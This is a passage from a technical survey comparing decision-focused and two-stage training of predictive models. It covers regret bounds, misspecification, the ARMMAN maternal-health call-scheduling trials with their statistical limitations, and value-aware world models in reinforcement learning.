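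El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, bound how far a component's expected decision loss can exceed its average loss on the training data. For a linear model that predicts *d* costs from *p* inputs, with *K* possible routes, the excess is at most

2ω√(2*dp* · log(*nK*²)/*n*) + ω√(log(1/δ)/(2*n*))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ω is an upper limit on the regret of any decision. The number of routes enters only through its logarithm, which matters because large networks have enormous numbers of routes.

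This bound holds for every component in the family at once, whatever its training loss, so it doesn't distinguish between the two methods. It is also a better guide to how regret shrinks with more examples than to how large regret is. For the 5-by-5 grid, with five inputs, 40 roads and 70 routes, the first term alone exceeds ω until there are about 30,000 examples.

To compare the two training methods, Hu and colleagues measure the complexity of the model family in the same way for each. If the family contains the true mean costs, both methods have regret of at most a constant times *n*^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case if the only assumption is that the best policy is in the policy class.

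### Near-ties and faster rates

The worst case involves problems in which the best two routes almost tie for a large share of inputs. Most real problems are easier than this. To describe how much easier, Hu and colleagues use a margin condition. For each input, let Δ be the gap in mean cost between the best route and the next best. The condition holds with exponent α if, for every δ > 0,

P(0 < Δ ≤ δ) ≤ (constant × δ)^α

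A larger α means near-ties are rarer. Every problem satisfies the condition with α = 0. In the threshold example, the gap is proportional to |*x*|, so the chance of a gap smaller than δ is proportional to δ, and α is 1. If the gap is never smaller than some fixed amount, the condition holds for every α. As Liu notes about a closely related condition, only the mean cost for each input matters, so costs can vary a lot from day to day without creating near-ties.

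Under this condition, regret is at most of order *n*^(−(1+α)/2) for two-stage training and *n*^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision-focused training, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The last two columns show how much more data each method needs to cut regret tenfold at these rates.

| α | Two-stage rate | Decision-focused rate | Extra data, two-stage | Extra data, decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
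| 0 | *n*^(−1/2) | *n*^(−1/2) | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | *n*^(−1) | *n*^(−2/3) | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | *n*^(−3/2) | *n*^(−3/4) | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 5 | *n*^(−3) | *n*^(−6/7) | 2.2 times | 15 times |

The row for α = 1 matches the simulated slopes. As α grows, the decision-focused rate approaches 1/*n* but never gets faster than that, while the two-stage rate keeps improving.

Both results require the model family to contain the true mean costs. The decision-focused result also requires that exact ties almost never happen. The two-stage result requires that a small average prediction error imply a small error at almost every input. Otherwise, a component could be accurate on average but badly wrong where the best route changes. Linear models and decision trees generally meet this requirement. A further technical condition is that blending any model in the family with the true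 one gives another model in the family.

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any policy class and any method that picks a policy from it, there is a problem that satisfies the margin condition and has its best policy in the class, but on which the method's regret is at least of order *n*^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). Better optimisation therefore can't beat this rate when the only assumption about the class is that it contains the best policy. Two-stage training can beat it because it also assumes that the family contains the true costs. In the threshold example, that extra assumption was the known slope.

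Flexible models can also work when the engineer doesn't know the formula for the mean cost, as long as the mean cost is smooth. If it is a function of *p* inputs with roughly β derivatives, two-stage training can reach a regret rate of *n*^(−β(1+α)/(2β+*p*)). With five inputs, β = 2 and α = 1, this is *n*^(−4/9). Either method achieves a faster rate with a correct formula, so the engineer who lacks one needs more data to reach the same regret.

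### What reverses the ranking

Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of the same size, with five inputs and mean road costs that were polynomials of degree 5. They used between 50 and 1,000 training examples and repeated each setting 50 times. They fitted three kinds of model, each with squared error and with SPO+.

| Model | What it can represent | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Correct linear model, using 31 polynomial terms | The true mean costs exactly | Squared error |
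| Wrong linear model, using only the five raw inputs | A poor approximation | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | A close approximation that improves with more data | Squared error |

Which training loss gives lower regret depends on how well the model can represent the costs. With the wrong linear model, SPO+ found better routes than squared error, but its regret was still high compared with the better models' regret. The kernel model trained on squared error did only slightly worse than the correct formula.

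The experiment tests SPO+ instead of exact minimisation of decision loss, which was too hard to compute. SPO+ is a different loss, so the theorems about decision-focused training don't directly apply to it. In the kernel comparison, Hu and colleagues had to train the SPO+ version by stochastic gradient descent when they had more than 500 examples, instead of solving the training problem with an optimisation program. Incomplete training may therefore account for some of the SPO+ version's higher regret.

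### What a small SPO+ loss guarantees

Elmachtoub and Grigas's consistency result covers only a component that reaches the lowest possible SPO+ loss. With finite data, training only gets close to that minimum, so an engineer needs to know how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is slightly above it. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) studies this question.

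How small the SPO+ loss must be to guarantee low regret depends on the shape of the set of allowed decisions. For sets with flat sides and corners, such as those in route problems, guaranteeing excess regret below ε requires an excess SPO+ loss of order ε², where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value any component could reach. Reducing the guaranteed excess regret tenfold therefore requires reducing the excess SPO+ loss a hundredfold. For sets with curved boundaries, such as portfolios with a smooth limit on concentration, the excess SPO+ loss need only be of order ε. A small change in predicted costs moves the best decision only slightly on a curved boundary, but it can move the decision to a different corner of a flat-sided set.

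Squared error has a similar guarantee. The excess regret is at most *D* times the square root of the excess squared error, so SPO+'s guarantee is no better in form on route problems.

The guarantee for SPO+ also compares the component with the best of all possible functions. A straight line fitted to curved costs may never come close to that standard, however much data it has, and the guarantee then gives little information about its regret. Hu and colleagues similarly object that the consistency result for SPO+ assumes a well-specified model, which is where they expect two-stage training to do better. The evidence for SPO+ with misspecified models therefore comes mainly from experiments such as the grid tests.

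### Nonlinear costs

The two methods can improve at different rates when costs are linear. If costs are smooth and nonlinear and the model is correct, regret shrinks as 1/*n* under both methods, but with different constants. For example, suppose the newsvendor from the first section, whose best order is the 70% quantile of demand, assumes that demand is normally distributed, knows that its standard deviation is 28.9 and needs to learn only its mean. The 70% quantile of a normal distribution is 0.524 standard deviations above the mean, so the vendor orders the estimated mean plus 15.1.

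Two-stage training estimates the mean by averaging past demand. Decision-focused training chooses the mean whose order would have cost least on past days, which means ordering the 70% quantile of the recorded demands. That quantile does not depend on how far each day's demand was above or below the order. If demand really is normal, the decision-focused order has 1.74 times the variance of the two-stage order in large samples. Average regret is proportional to this variance, so it is also 74% higher.

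Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, which compares three methods. Two-stage training fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Decision-focused training chooses the parameters whose decisions would have given the lowest loss on the data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have given the lowest loss on the data.

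If the model is correct, then in large samples two-stage training is the least likely to exceed any given level of regret, followed by decision-focused training and then sample average approximation, although ties are possible. This ranking, called first-order stochastic dominance, is stronger than a comparison of average regret because it also covers rare large regrets. In the newsvendor example, decision-focused training and sample average approximation are equivalent because each possible mean leads to a different order quantity.

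The proof uses the fact that cost is flat at its minimum. Near the best parameters θ₀, regret is approximately

½(θ − θ₀)ᵀ*H*(θ − θ₀)

where *H* is the curvature of the expected cost. Both model-based methods have the same *H*, so the method with the smaller estimation error has the smaller regret. A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest estimation error possible in large samples. The theorem extends to decisions with constraints and to decisions that depend on an input. It does need smooth expected costs and a unique best set of parameters. In the basic version without inputs, its assumptions also imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, so that version doesn't cover models with many redundant parameters.

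### When the model is wrong

If the model is misspecified, the ranking of the three methods reverses once there is enough data. Suppose the newsvendor's demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, but the vendor still assumes a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Two-stage training converges to an order of 65.1 instead of the optimal 70, which costs an extra 1.2 a day however many days of records the vendor collects. Decision-focused training approaches 70 as the records accumulate.

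With few records, however, the two-stage order can still be better because it is less noisy:

| Days of records | Average daily regret, two-stage | Average daily regret, decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The theorems from 2023 don't capture this gradual change, because in their large-sample limit the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, addresses this gap by splitting regret into parts that shrink at different speeds.

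The largest part is the regret that remains with unlimited data, like the newsvendor's 1.2. It is never larger for decision-focused training than for two-stage training. The next part shrinks as *n*^(−1/2). Decision-focused training doesn't have this part because it settles at the lowest cost the model can reach, where the cost curve is flat and a small error in the parameters barely changes the cost. Two-stage training can settle where the curve slopes, as it does at 65.1, and there each error noticeably raises or lowers regret. These changes cancel on average, so avoiding them makes regret less variable but doesn't lower its mean.

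Two-stage training can have the advantage in the last part, which shrinks as 1/*n*, but this is certain only when the model is correct or nearly correct. So with a nearly correct model, two-stage training can be less likely to produce very large regrets, even though its regret eventually settles at a slightly higher level.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares misspecification directly with the noise from limited data by letting the gap between the model and the truth shrink as the sample grows. This is a mathematical device for studying cases where both sources of error matter, not a claim that the real process changes with the size of the dataset.

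If the misspecification is much smaller than the sampling noise, two-stage training has the lowest regret, followed by decision-focused training and then sample average approximation. If it is much larger, the order reverses. When the two are about equal, two-stage training has the least variance and the most bias, sample average approximation has the most variance and the least bias, and any of the three methods can have the lowest regret.

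Lan and colleagues simulated a newsvendor with several products whose mean demands all depend on one unknown number. Decision-focused training had the lowest regret of the three methods in the balanced case. They tested only two forms of misspecification, so this doesn't establish that decision-focused training usually has the lowest regret in such cases.

They also show that some misspecification does almost no harm. Suppose that demand follows a distorted normal distribution, and that the distortion is, to a first approximation, a change in the mean. The true distribution is outside the normal family, but two-stage training absorbs the distortion by shifting its estimate of the mean, so the decision has almost no bias. Failing a test for normality is therefore not enough reason to abandon two-stage training unless the model's error also changes the decision.

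### Choosing without knowing the misspecification

An engineer can't observe how misspecified the model is, but can compare the costs of both methods' decisions on held-out data. If the two-stage component's costs level off as the training set grows while the decision-focused component's keep falling, the model is probably biasing the decisions. The engineer can then switch the training loss or make the model more flexible. Hu and colleagues' grid results suggest trying a more flexible model first, at least when costs are linear.

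Small differences are hard to detect on held-out data. In the newsvendor example with evenly spread demand, ordering 70 instead of 65.1 saves 1.2 a day on average, but the daily saving has a standard deviation of about 22. The vendor would need about 1,400 held-out days for the average saving to reach twice its standard error. When a comparison is this close, it is reasonable to choose on other grounds. Hu and colleagues point out that two-stage training works with any regression method and produces predictions that people can check and reuse if the constraints change.

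Decision-focused training is easier to justify when the model must be simple, for example so that people can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. A shallow decision tree is almost certainly misspecified, but minimising decision loss exactly still leads towards the best policy such a tree can produce. Nonlinear costs can also favour decision-focused training, because two-stage training may then have to learn a whole probability distribution instead of a mean.

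The suspected misspecification also affects which data are worth collecting. Liu recommends concentrating on inputs whose predicted costs are close to a boundary between routes. If all the plausible costs for an input lead to the same route, more data there can't change the decision. But in the threshold example, where the slope of the line is known, examples far from the switch are as useful to two-stage training as examples near it. Concentrating on the boundary therefore helps most when the engineer doubts that the model's formula holds everywhere.

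### Decisions outside these bounds

All these results assume the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bounds for linear costs also assume complete cost records and a known set of allowed decisions. When the constraints are uncertain, even a perfect forecast of their mean can mislead because, as Liu notes, a plan that fits the average capacity may be impossible to carry out on many days.

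Hu and colleagues leave open what happens when the records contain only the total cost of past decisions, when the learner makes a sequence of decisions, and when it learns as data arrive. In a sequence, a poor choice can change which situations come up later, so regret depends on more than the average error over a fixed set of inputs. Planning with a learned model therefore needs separate error bounds.

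Decisions that change the data violate the assumption of a fixed distribution. For a navigation service whose forecasts redirect traffic, results that rely on this assumption describe regret only on traffic from before the service launched. More records from that period would reduce sampling noise but would not show how drivers respond to the forecasts.

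## Scheduling health workers' calls in India: a randomised trial

Most of the evidence for decision-focused training comes from simulations and recorded data. The first large field trial took place in India, where the non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many gradually stop listening, and 22% leave the programme within three months. A call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but staff can call only a few hundred women a week. Verma, Mate and colleagues tested whether decision-focused training helps choose which women to call (*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, 2023).

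This problem is harder than route planning because each week's calls affect which women need a call later. The records are also incomplete because they show how a woman behaved in a given week either after a call or without one, but never both.

### The value of a call

A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether a health worker calls her, which gives four probabilities for each woman. The component predicts these from data such as her age, income, education and stage of pregnancy. The aim is to have as many women as possible engaged over the long run. This is a restless bandit problem. A bandit problem involves repeatedly choosing among options with uncertain rewards, and this one is "restless" because women start and stop listening even when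 nobody calls them.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of women is computationally intractable, so the system uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Imagine that the programme receives a small bonus each week it doesn't call a particular woman. Her index is the bonus at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. The staff call the women with the highest indices. Setting the two options equal gives

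index = γ × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*V*₁ − *V*₀)

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are her chances of being engaged next week with and without a call, and γ is the weight on next week relative to this one. *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the total future value, including bonuses, if she is engaged and if she isn't.

For example, suppose two women have stopped listening. Once engaged, each has a 90% chance of staying engaged from one week to the next, with or without a call, and γ is 0.9.

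| | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging without a call | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of engaging with a call | 40% | 80% |
| Value of being engaged, *V*₁ − *V*₀ | 3.57 | 1.56 |
| Whittle index | 0.96 | 0.42 |

A call raises both women's chances by 30 points, but woman B will probably start listening again anyway. Woman A should get the call.

Some prediction errors matter much more than others. If the component overestimates woman A's chances both with and without a call by 10 percentage points, her index falls to 0.73 and she still gets the call. If it predicts her chance without a call correctly but puts her chance with a call at 20% instead of 40%, her index falls to 0.32 and the call goes to woman B.

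The records contain little information about this second kind of error. The training data covered 19,944 women over five weeks, and only 3% of the week-to-week transitions followed a call. Two-stage training fits the four probabilities to these transitions by maximum likelihood, so about 97% of its examples show what women do when nobody calls them.

### Training through the ranking

Decision-focused training used the same data and the same kind of neural network, but adjusted the network to improve the estimated value of the resulting call schedule. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, had worked out how to pass a gradient through each step:

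d value/d parameters = (d value/d calls) × (d calls/d indices) × (d indices/d probabilities) × (d probabilities/d parameters)

The last factor is computed as in ordinary neural-network training. To differentiate the indices, the researchers first compute each woman's index by a standard search, which also shows whether calling is worthwhile in each state. With those choices fixed, the index and the two values *V*₀ and *V*₁ solve three linear equations whose coefficients are the predicted probabilities. Differentiating these equations shows how a small change in any probability changes the index.

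The choice of whom to call is a step function, like the choice of route, so during training Wang and colleagues replace the strict cut-off with a call probability that rises smoothly with the index.

The remaining factor requires off-policy evaluation, which uses records from an old schedule to estimate how well a new one would have worked. It gives more weight to recorded outcomes that the new schedule would have made more likely. Suppose a woman had a 3% chance of a call under the old schedule and would have a 60% chance under the new one. If she received a call, her outcome counts 20 times as much as usual. If she didn't, it counts about 0.4 times as much. The weights multiply from week to week, so a few women can dominate the estimate. Wang and colleagues divide by the average weight to limit this, but Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, warn that such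 estimates need extensive tuning and are often unstable when data are limited.

If women like woman A tended to keep listening after past calls, the gradient raises their indices, which can move them up the ranking. It can raise an index by increasing the predicted chance of engaging if called or by lowering the predicted chance of engaging if not called.

Wang and colleagues first tried the method on records from an earlier ARMMAN study. For groups of 639 women and 18 calls a week over seven weeks, they estimated that two-stage training would lead women to listen to about 15 more messages than with no calls, roughly the same as choosing women at random. They estimated about 50 more for decision-focused training. Both figures are off-policy estimates of the kind that decision-focused training uses, but for women outside the training set. A separate simulation built from the data also favoured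 decision-focused training.

### The trial

For the field trial, Verma and colleagues selected 9,000 women who had listened to at least one message in the previous 30 days. They randomly divided the women into three groups of 3,000, balanced for background and initial engagement. For six weeks, health workers called 300 women a week in each of two groups, following a two-stage schedule in one and a decision-focused schedule in the other. The third group, the control, received no calls from health workers. All three groups continued to receive the recorded messages, and the researchers followed them for four weeks after the health workers' calls ended.

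The main outcome was the cumulative number of engagement drops. For each woman and week, the researchers subtracted her engagement that week (1 if she was engaged, 0 if not) from her engagement at the start, then added up the results. A woman who was engaged at the start but not in eight later weeks adds eight drops, while one who starts listening during the trial reduces the total.

| Group | Drops prevented relative to control | Reduction | p-value against control |
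|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |

The control group had 1,765 drops. Decision-focused scheduling prevented about 0.31 drops per call, compared with 0.10 for two-stage scheduling. The p-values come from regressions that adjust for the women's characteristics.

Only the decision-focused group did significantly better than control, but this doesn't establish that it did better than the two-stage group. Verma and colleagues report no direct test between the two methods on the main outcome. Their published coefficients and p-values imply a standard error of about 250 drops for a comparison between two groups. The two methods differ by 379 drops, or about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.13. The best estimate favours decision-focused training, but a difference this large could also arise by chance.

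The researchers compared the methods directly on how much each woman's listening changed between the two weeks before her call and the two weeks after it. Average listening time rose by 17 seconds per message in the decision-focused group and 7 seconds in the two-stage group. The differences on this and two similar measures were significant at the 5% level. However, the two methods chose different women. If one method tends to choose women who are listening unusually little in the fortnight before the call, their listening will rise afterwards even if the calls have no effect.

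### Which predictions improved

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour during it and compared them with the predictions.

| Measure | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, women who should rank highest | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the predicted top group that belonged there | 22% | 41% |

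Decision-focused training made the predictions less accurate overall but slightly more accurate for the women with the most to gain from a call. This gain in accuracy was small compared with the improvement in the ranking. The predicted indices formed two separate clusters in the decision-focused group and one in the two-stage group. Verma and colleagues interpret the two clusters as a sign that the network learned a boundary between women to call and women not to call.

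These "true" probabilities are rough estimates. Each woman received at most one call, so her record includes at most one week immediately after a call. The comparison can suggest why one schedule did better, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised outcome.

The predictions also depend on the number of calls available. In a simulation with 100 women and 20 calls at each step, training for a different number of calls reduced performance by up to 6%. A two-stage component doesn't need retraining when the number of calls changes.

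In another simulation, the advantage of decision-focused training shrank as more data became available. In the previous section's newsvendor example, by contrast, the two-stage method did better with few records. Learning a useful ranking may be easier here than achieving a small average error, but the simulation doesn't isolate the cause.

### When women compete for calls

The trial's p-values may also be unreliable. Standard tests assume that each woman's outcome is independent of the others', but the women in a group compete for the same 300 calls. If a woman with a very high index joins the group, someone else loses a call. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual theory behind the tests therefore doesn't apply, and that Verma and colleagues had acknowledged that the tests weren't guaranteed to be valid.

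In Boehmer and colleagues' simulations, this dependence had little effect on the reliability of the basic comparison between groups. About 95% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, as they should. The version that adjusts for women's characteristics, which Verma and colleagues used, was less reliable, and in one simulation its coverage was off by 10 percentage points.

The larger problem was noise, because comparing whole groups includes the women who never received a call, whose outcomes differ between groups only by chance. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) adds that two schedules often make the same decision about the same person, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the ARMMAN trial, each schedule reached 1,800 of 3,000 women. If both had ranked the same group, they would have had at least 600 women in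 common, or about 1,080 if each had chosen at random.

Boehmer and colleagues solve this by also running the scheduling program on the control group, without making the calls, to identify the women it would have selected. They then compare these women with those it selected in the treated group and ignore everyone else. In simulations, this made the confidence intervals about a third as wide. In some settings, the whole-group comparison needed up to ten times as many participants to reach the same precision.

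They then reanalysed the trial across all 1,800 women selected by each schedule, and still could not establish a positive effect for two-stage scheduling. For decision-focused scheduling, the lower end of the confidence interval was around zero, so the evidence for an average benefit was borderline.

The early calls had clearer effects. Decision-focused scheduling significantly increased engagement among women selected in the first week, and the result held when the researchers added weeks two to five. The first weeks of two-stage calls also had a significant effect after the researchers adjusted for the women's characteristics. This makes sense because a good schedule calls the women with the most to gain first. By the sixth week, the calls had reached 60% of the group, including many women who were less likely to benefit.

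Following the women for 25 weeks instead of 10 strengthened the evidence that well-chosen calls help, which suggests that a call's effects last for months. Boehmer and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for the difference between two policies, but they don't report one for the two schedules in this trial. Their reanalysis therefore doesn't settle which training method chooses calls better.

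### An earlier success for two-stage training

The two-stage group's weak result is surprising because a two-stage system had done well in an earlier trial. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. ARMMAN called one group on a two-stage schedule and another in order of enrolment, and initiated no calls to the third. Staff made an average of 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups for seven weeks, reaching about 20% of the women in each.

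To predict engagement, this system instead sorted past participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved in weeks without a call. It then pooled the records in each cluster to estimate what happened after calls. Pooling helped because each woman's own records had too little data on calls. A second model assigned new women to clusters based on their background.

| Trial and schedule | Drops prevented | Drops prevented per call | p-value against control |
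|---|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women, two-stage | 622 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| 23,003 women, enrolment order | 101 | 0.06 | 0.740 |
| 9,000 women, two-stage | 181 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 9,000 women, decision-focused | 560 | 0.31 | 0.024 |

The earlier two-stage system prevented more drops per call than the later decision-focused system. The trials aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one followed women for a shorter time and called a smaller share of them, which made it easier to concentrate on the best candidates. Still, a two-stage system can evidently choose well. Its advantage in the direct comparison with enrolment order had a p-value of 0.098.

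Later two-stage systems did worse. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* describes two further studies in January and May 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 women, in which the calls prevented no significant number of drops. Better overall accuracy did not explain the results:

| Study | Average prediction error | Error at the top of the ranking | Field performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0.382 | 0.436 | Best |
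| May 2022 | 0.345 | 0.486 | Second |
| January 2022 | 0.451 | 0.495 | Worst |

The May 2022 system had the most accurate probabilities but prevented fewer drops than the 2021 system. The ranking error for the 200 highest-ranked women matched the field results better. It measures how far these women were from their correct positions, as a fraction of the list's length. A random ranking would score just under 0.5, and both 2022 systems scored close to that. With only three studies, though, any measure has a one-in-six chance of ordering them correctly by luck.

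The 9,000-woman trial therefore compared decision-focused training with only one two-stage system, at a time when such systems were performing poorly. It didn't test a two-stage system that gave more weight to the rare transitions after calls. That might have helped, as weighting errors by their cost did in the electricity example.

ARMMAN put its scheduling system, SAHELI, into regular use in April 2022 and later switched it to decision-focused training. The system had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025. *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the project by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), concludes that a slightly inaccurate model that leads to better decisions is far more valuable than an accurate one that doesn't. The trial results are consistent with this, but the review overstates them in one place by describing the 560 prevented drops as the advantage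 over two-stage scheduling, which was 379.

### Listening and health

Both training methods are meant to keep women listening, which doesn't necessarily improve their health. A woman counts as engaged after listening to 30 seconds of one message, whether or not she learns anything from it. Decision-focused training improves decisions only for the outcome that engineers choose to measure. If the women who are easiest to keep listening aren't those who would benefit most from the information, a schedule that keeps more women listening could improve health less than one that keeps fewer.

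Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether the calls also changed what women knew and did. They enrolled 34,453 women in three successive cohorts and randomly divided each cohort into a group eligible for calls and a control group. The decision-focused system selected 4,495 women in the eligible group for calls and identified 4,495 in the control group whom it would have selected. Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who received calls and fell by 8.5% among those identified in the control group.

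Interviewers who didn't know which group each woman belonged to then surveyed 701 women who had received calls and 850 from the control group. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women with similar Whittle indices and highlighted three results from the first two cohorts:

| Survey answer | Control | Received a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
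| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight was 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The differences would be useful if they were real, but the evidence is weak. The iron result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers list 22 questions, so about one should be significant by chance even if the calls had no effect, and two were. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 22 tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its members listening more even without calls.

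The birth-weight question is also hard to interpret. The paper treats it as a test of knowledge, but a mother who correctly reported a weight below 2.5 kg received no credit. Almost all the women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The difference could therefore mean that the babies were heavier, that the mothers reported their weights differently, or that the two samples were not alike.

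The survey method gives reason to suspect the last of these. Among the treated women, the researchers surveyed only those who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of the women selected. They could not filter the control group in the same way, because nobody had tried to call those women. Women who answer such calls may also be more likely to take supplements. Matching on the Whittle index doesn't remove this difference, since two women with the same index can differ in how readily they answer the phone.

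The study also had no two-stage group, so even if the calls improved health, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from decision-focused training. Calls to women chosen by a two-stage system, or at random, might have helped too.

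## World models trained to predict value

In the health programme, four probabilities were enough to describe how a woman might respond to calls. A robot or a game-playing program meets far more situations, so engineers train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what each action will lead to. Given a state, such as the angle of a pole and the speed of the cart beneath it, and an action, such as a push to the left, the world model predicts the next state.

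A planner chooses actions by simulating sequences of them in the world model, adding up the predicted rewards (scores for how well each step went) and beginning the sequence with the highest total. Planners can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so many also use a value function *V*(*s*), which estimates the total future reward from state *s*. As in the health programme, the weight γ discounts later rewards.

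Here the world model is the component and the planner is the decision maker. Engineers usually train the model on a local loss, fitting it to recorded next states by maximum likelihood. Several methods instead train the model to predict the values the planner uses.

### Better predictions, worse control

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's predictions can improve while the planner's results get much worse. The paper named this problem objective mismatch because the model is trained to maximize likelihood, while the planner tries to maximize reward.

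Their clearest experiment used cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart must keep a pole balanced. They started with a trained model, which the planner used to earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, while heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. In one example, the planned actions hardly changed except for a spike at a single moment.

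This was a deliberate attack, so it proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Lambert and colleagues therefore also compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 ordinarily trained cartpole models and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship to reward. The planner needs accurate predictions along the paths it might take, and a score averaged over all states is a poor measure of that accuracy.

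Giving more weight to data near the best path helped the cartpole planner learn from fewer examples. But the engineer has to know the best path in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

Small errors can also grow, because a planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 46 papers that propose solutions, adds that a planner can exploit these errors. The planner searches for the highest predicted reward, and sometimes that prediction is high only because the model is wrong.

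### A loss based on value

In 2017, Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which ignores prediction errors that don't change the expected value of the next state. Write *P* for the real distribution of next states after some action and *P̂* for the model's. For a value function *V*, the loss is

(E[*V*(*s*′) | *s*′ from *P̂*] − E[*V*(*s*′) | *s*′ from *P*])²

Nobody knows the right value function before planning, so the 2017 version minimised the largest loss over a set of candidates, which is hard to do. In 2018, Farahmand introduced an iterative version that replaces the set with the current value estimate *V*ₖ. The learner fits the model using *V*ₖ, uses the model to compute a better estimate *V*ₖ₊₁, and repeats. The value function has to stay fixed while the model trains, because otherwise training could reduce the loss to zero by giving every state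 the same value.

An identity in Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, connects this loss to planning. Suppose the model has the right rewards. Write *J*(π) for the real value of a policy π, *Ĵ*(π) for its value inside the model and *V*^π for its real value function. Then

*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of (E[*V*^π(*s*′) | *P̂*] − E[*V*^π(*s*′) | *P*])

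where the average is over the states that the policy visits inside the model. If the model's expected next value is never wrong by more than ε, it misjudges the policy by at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.9. A planner might overrate the policy it chooses by 0.9 and underrate the best policy by 0.9, so its regret is at most 1.8.

The corresponding guarantee for likelihood training is much looser. In Wei and colleagues' version, when γ is 0.9, the error can reach 127 times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the square root of the model's prediction error. The bound also includes a term that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. It is loose because it has to hold even if every wrong prediction does as much harm as possible.

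The value-based guarantee requires the model's errors to be small under the value functions of both the chosen policy and the best one. The learner doesn't have the best policy's value function yet, so the iterative loss measures the model's error only under the current value estimate.

### Which models count as equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves. Planning algorithms repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which replaces a state's value with the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

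*T*_π*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions will get the same results from either model, so the engineer can choose whichever is easier to learn.

Adding policies or value functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Requiring equivalence for 4 suitably independent policies and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 200 of them free. With 10 independent value functions, none are left free, and only the true transition probabilities qualify. A model that supports every possible plan and goal therefore has to be accurate.

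The principle is most useful when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can then fail to find a model that is exactly right for planning, even when the model family contains one.

### When the value estimate changes

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. Turning left leads to a corridor, but the world model predicts a ramp. Going straight leads to a loading bay, as the model predicts. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and neither move earns an immediate reward.

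| | Early value estimates | Later value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, where a left turn really leads | 5 | 9 |
| Ramp, where the model predicts it leads | 5 | 5 |
| Loading bay, straight on | 6 | 6 |
| Value-aware loss for the left turn | 0 | 16 |
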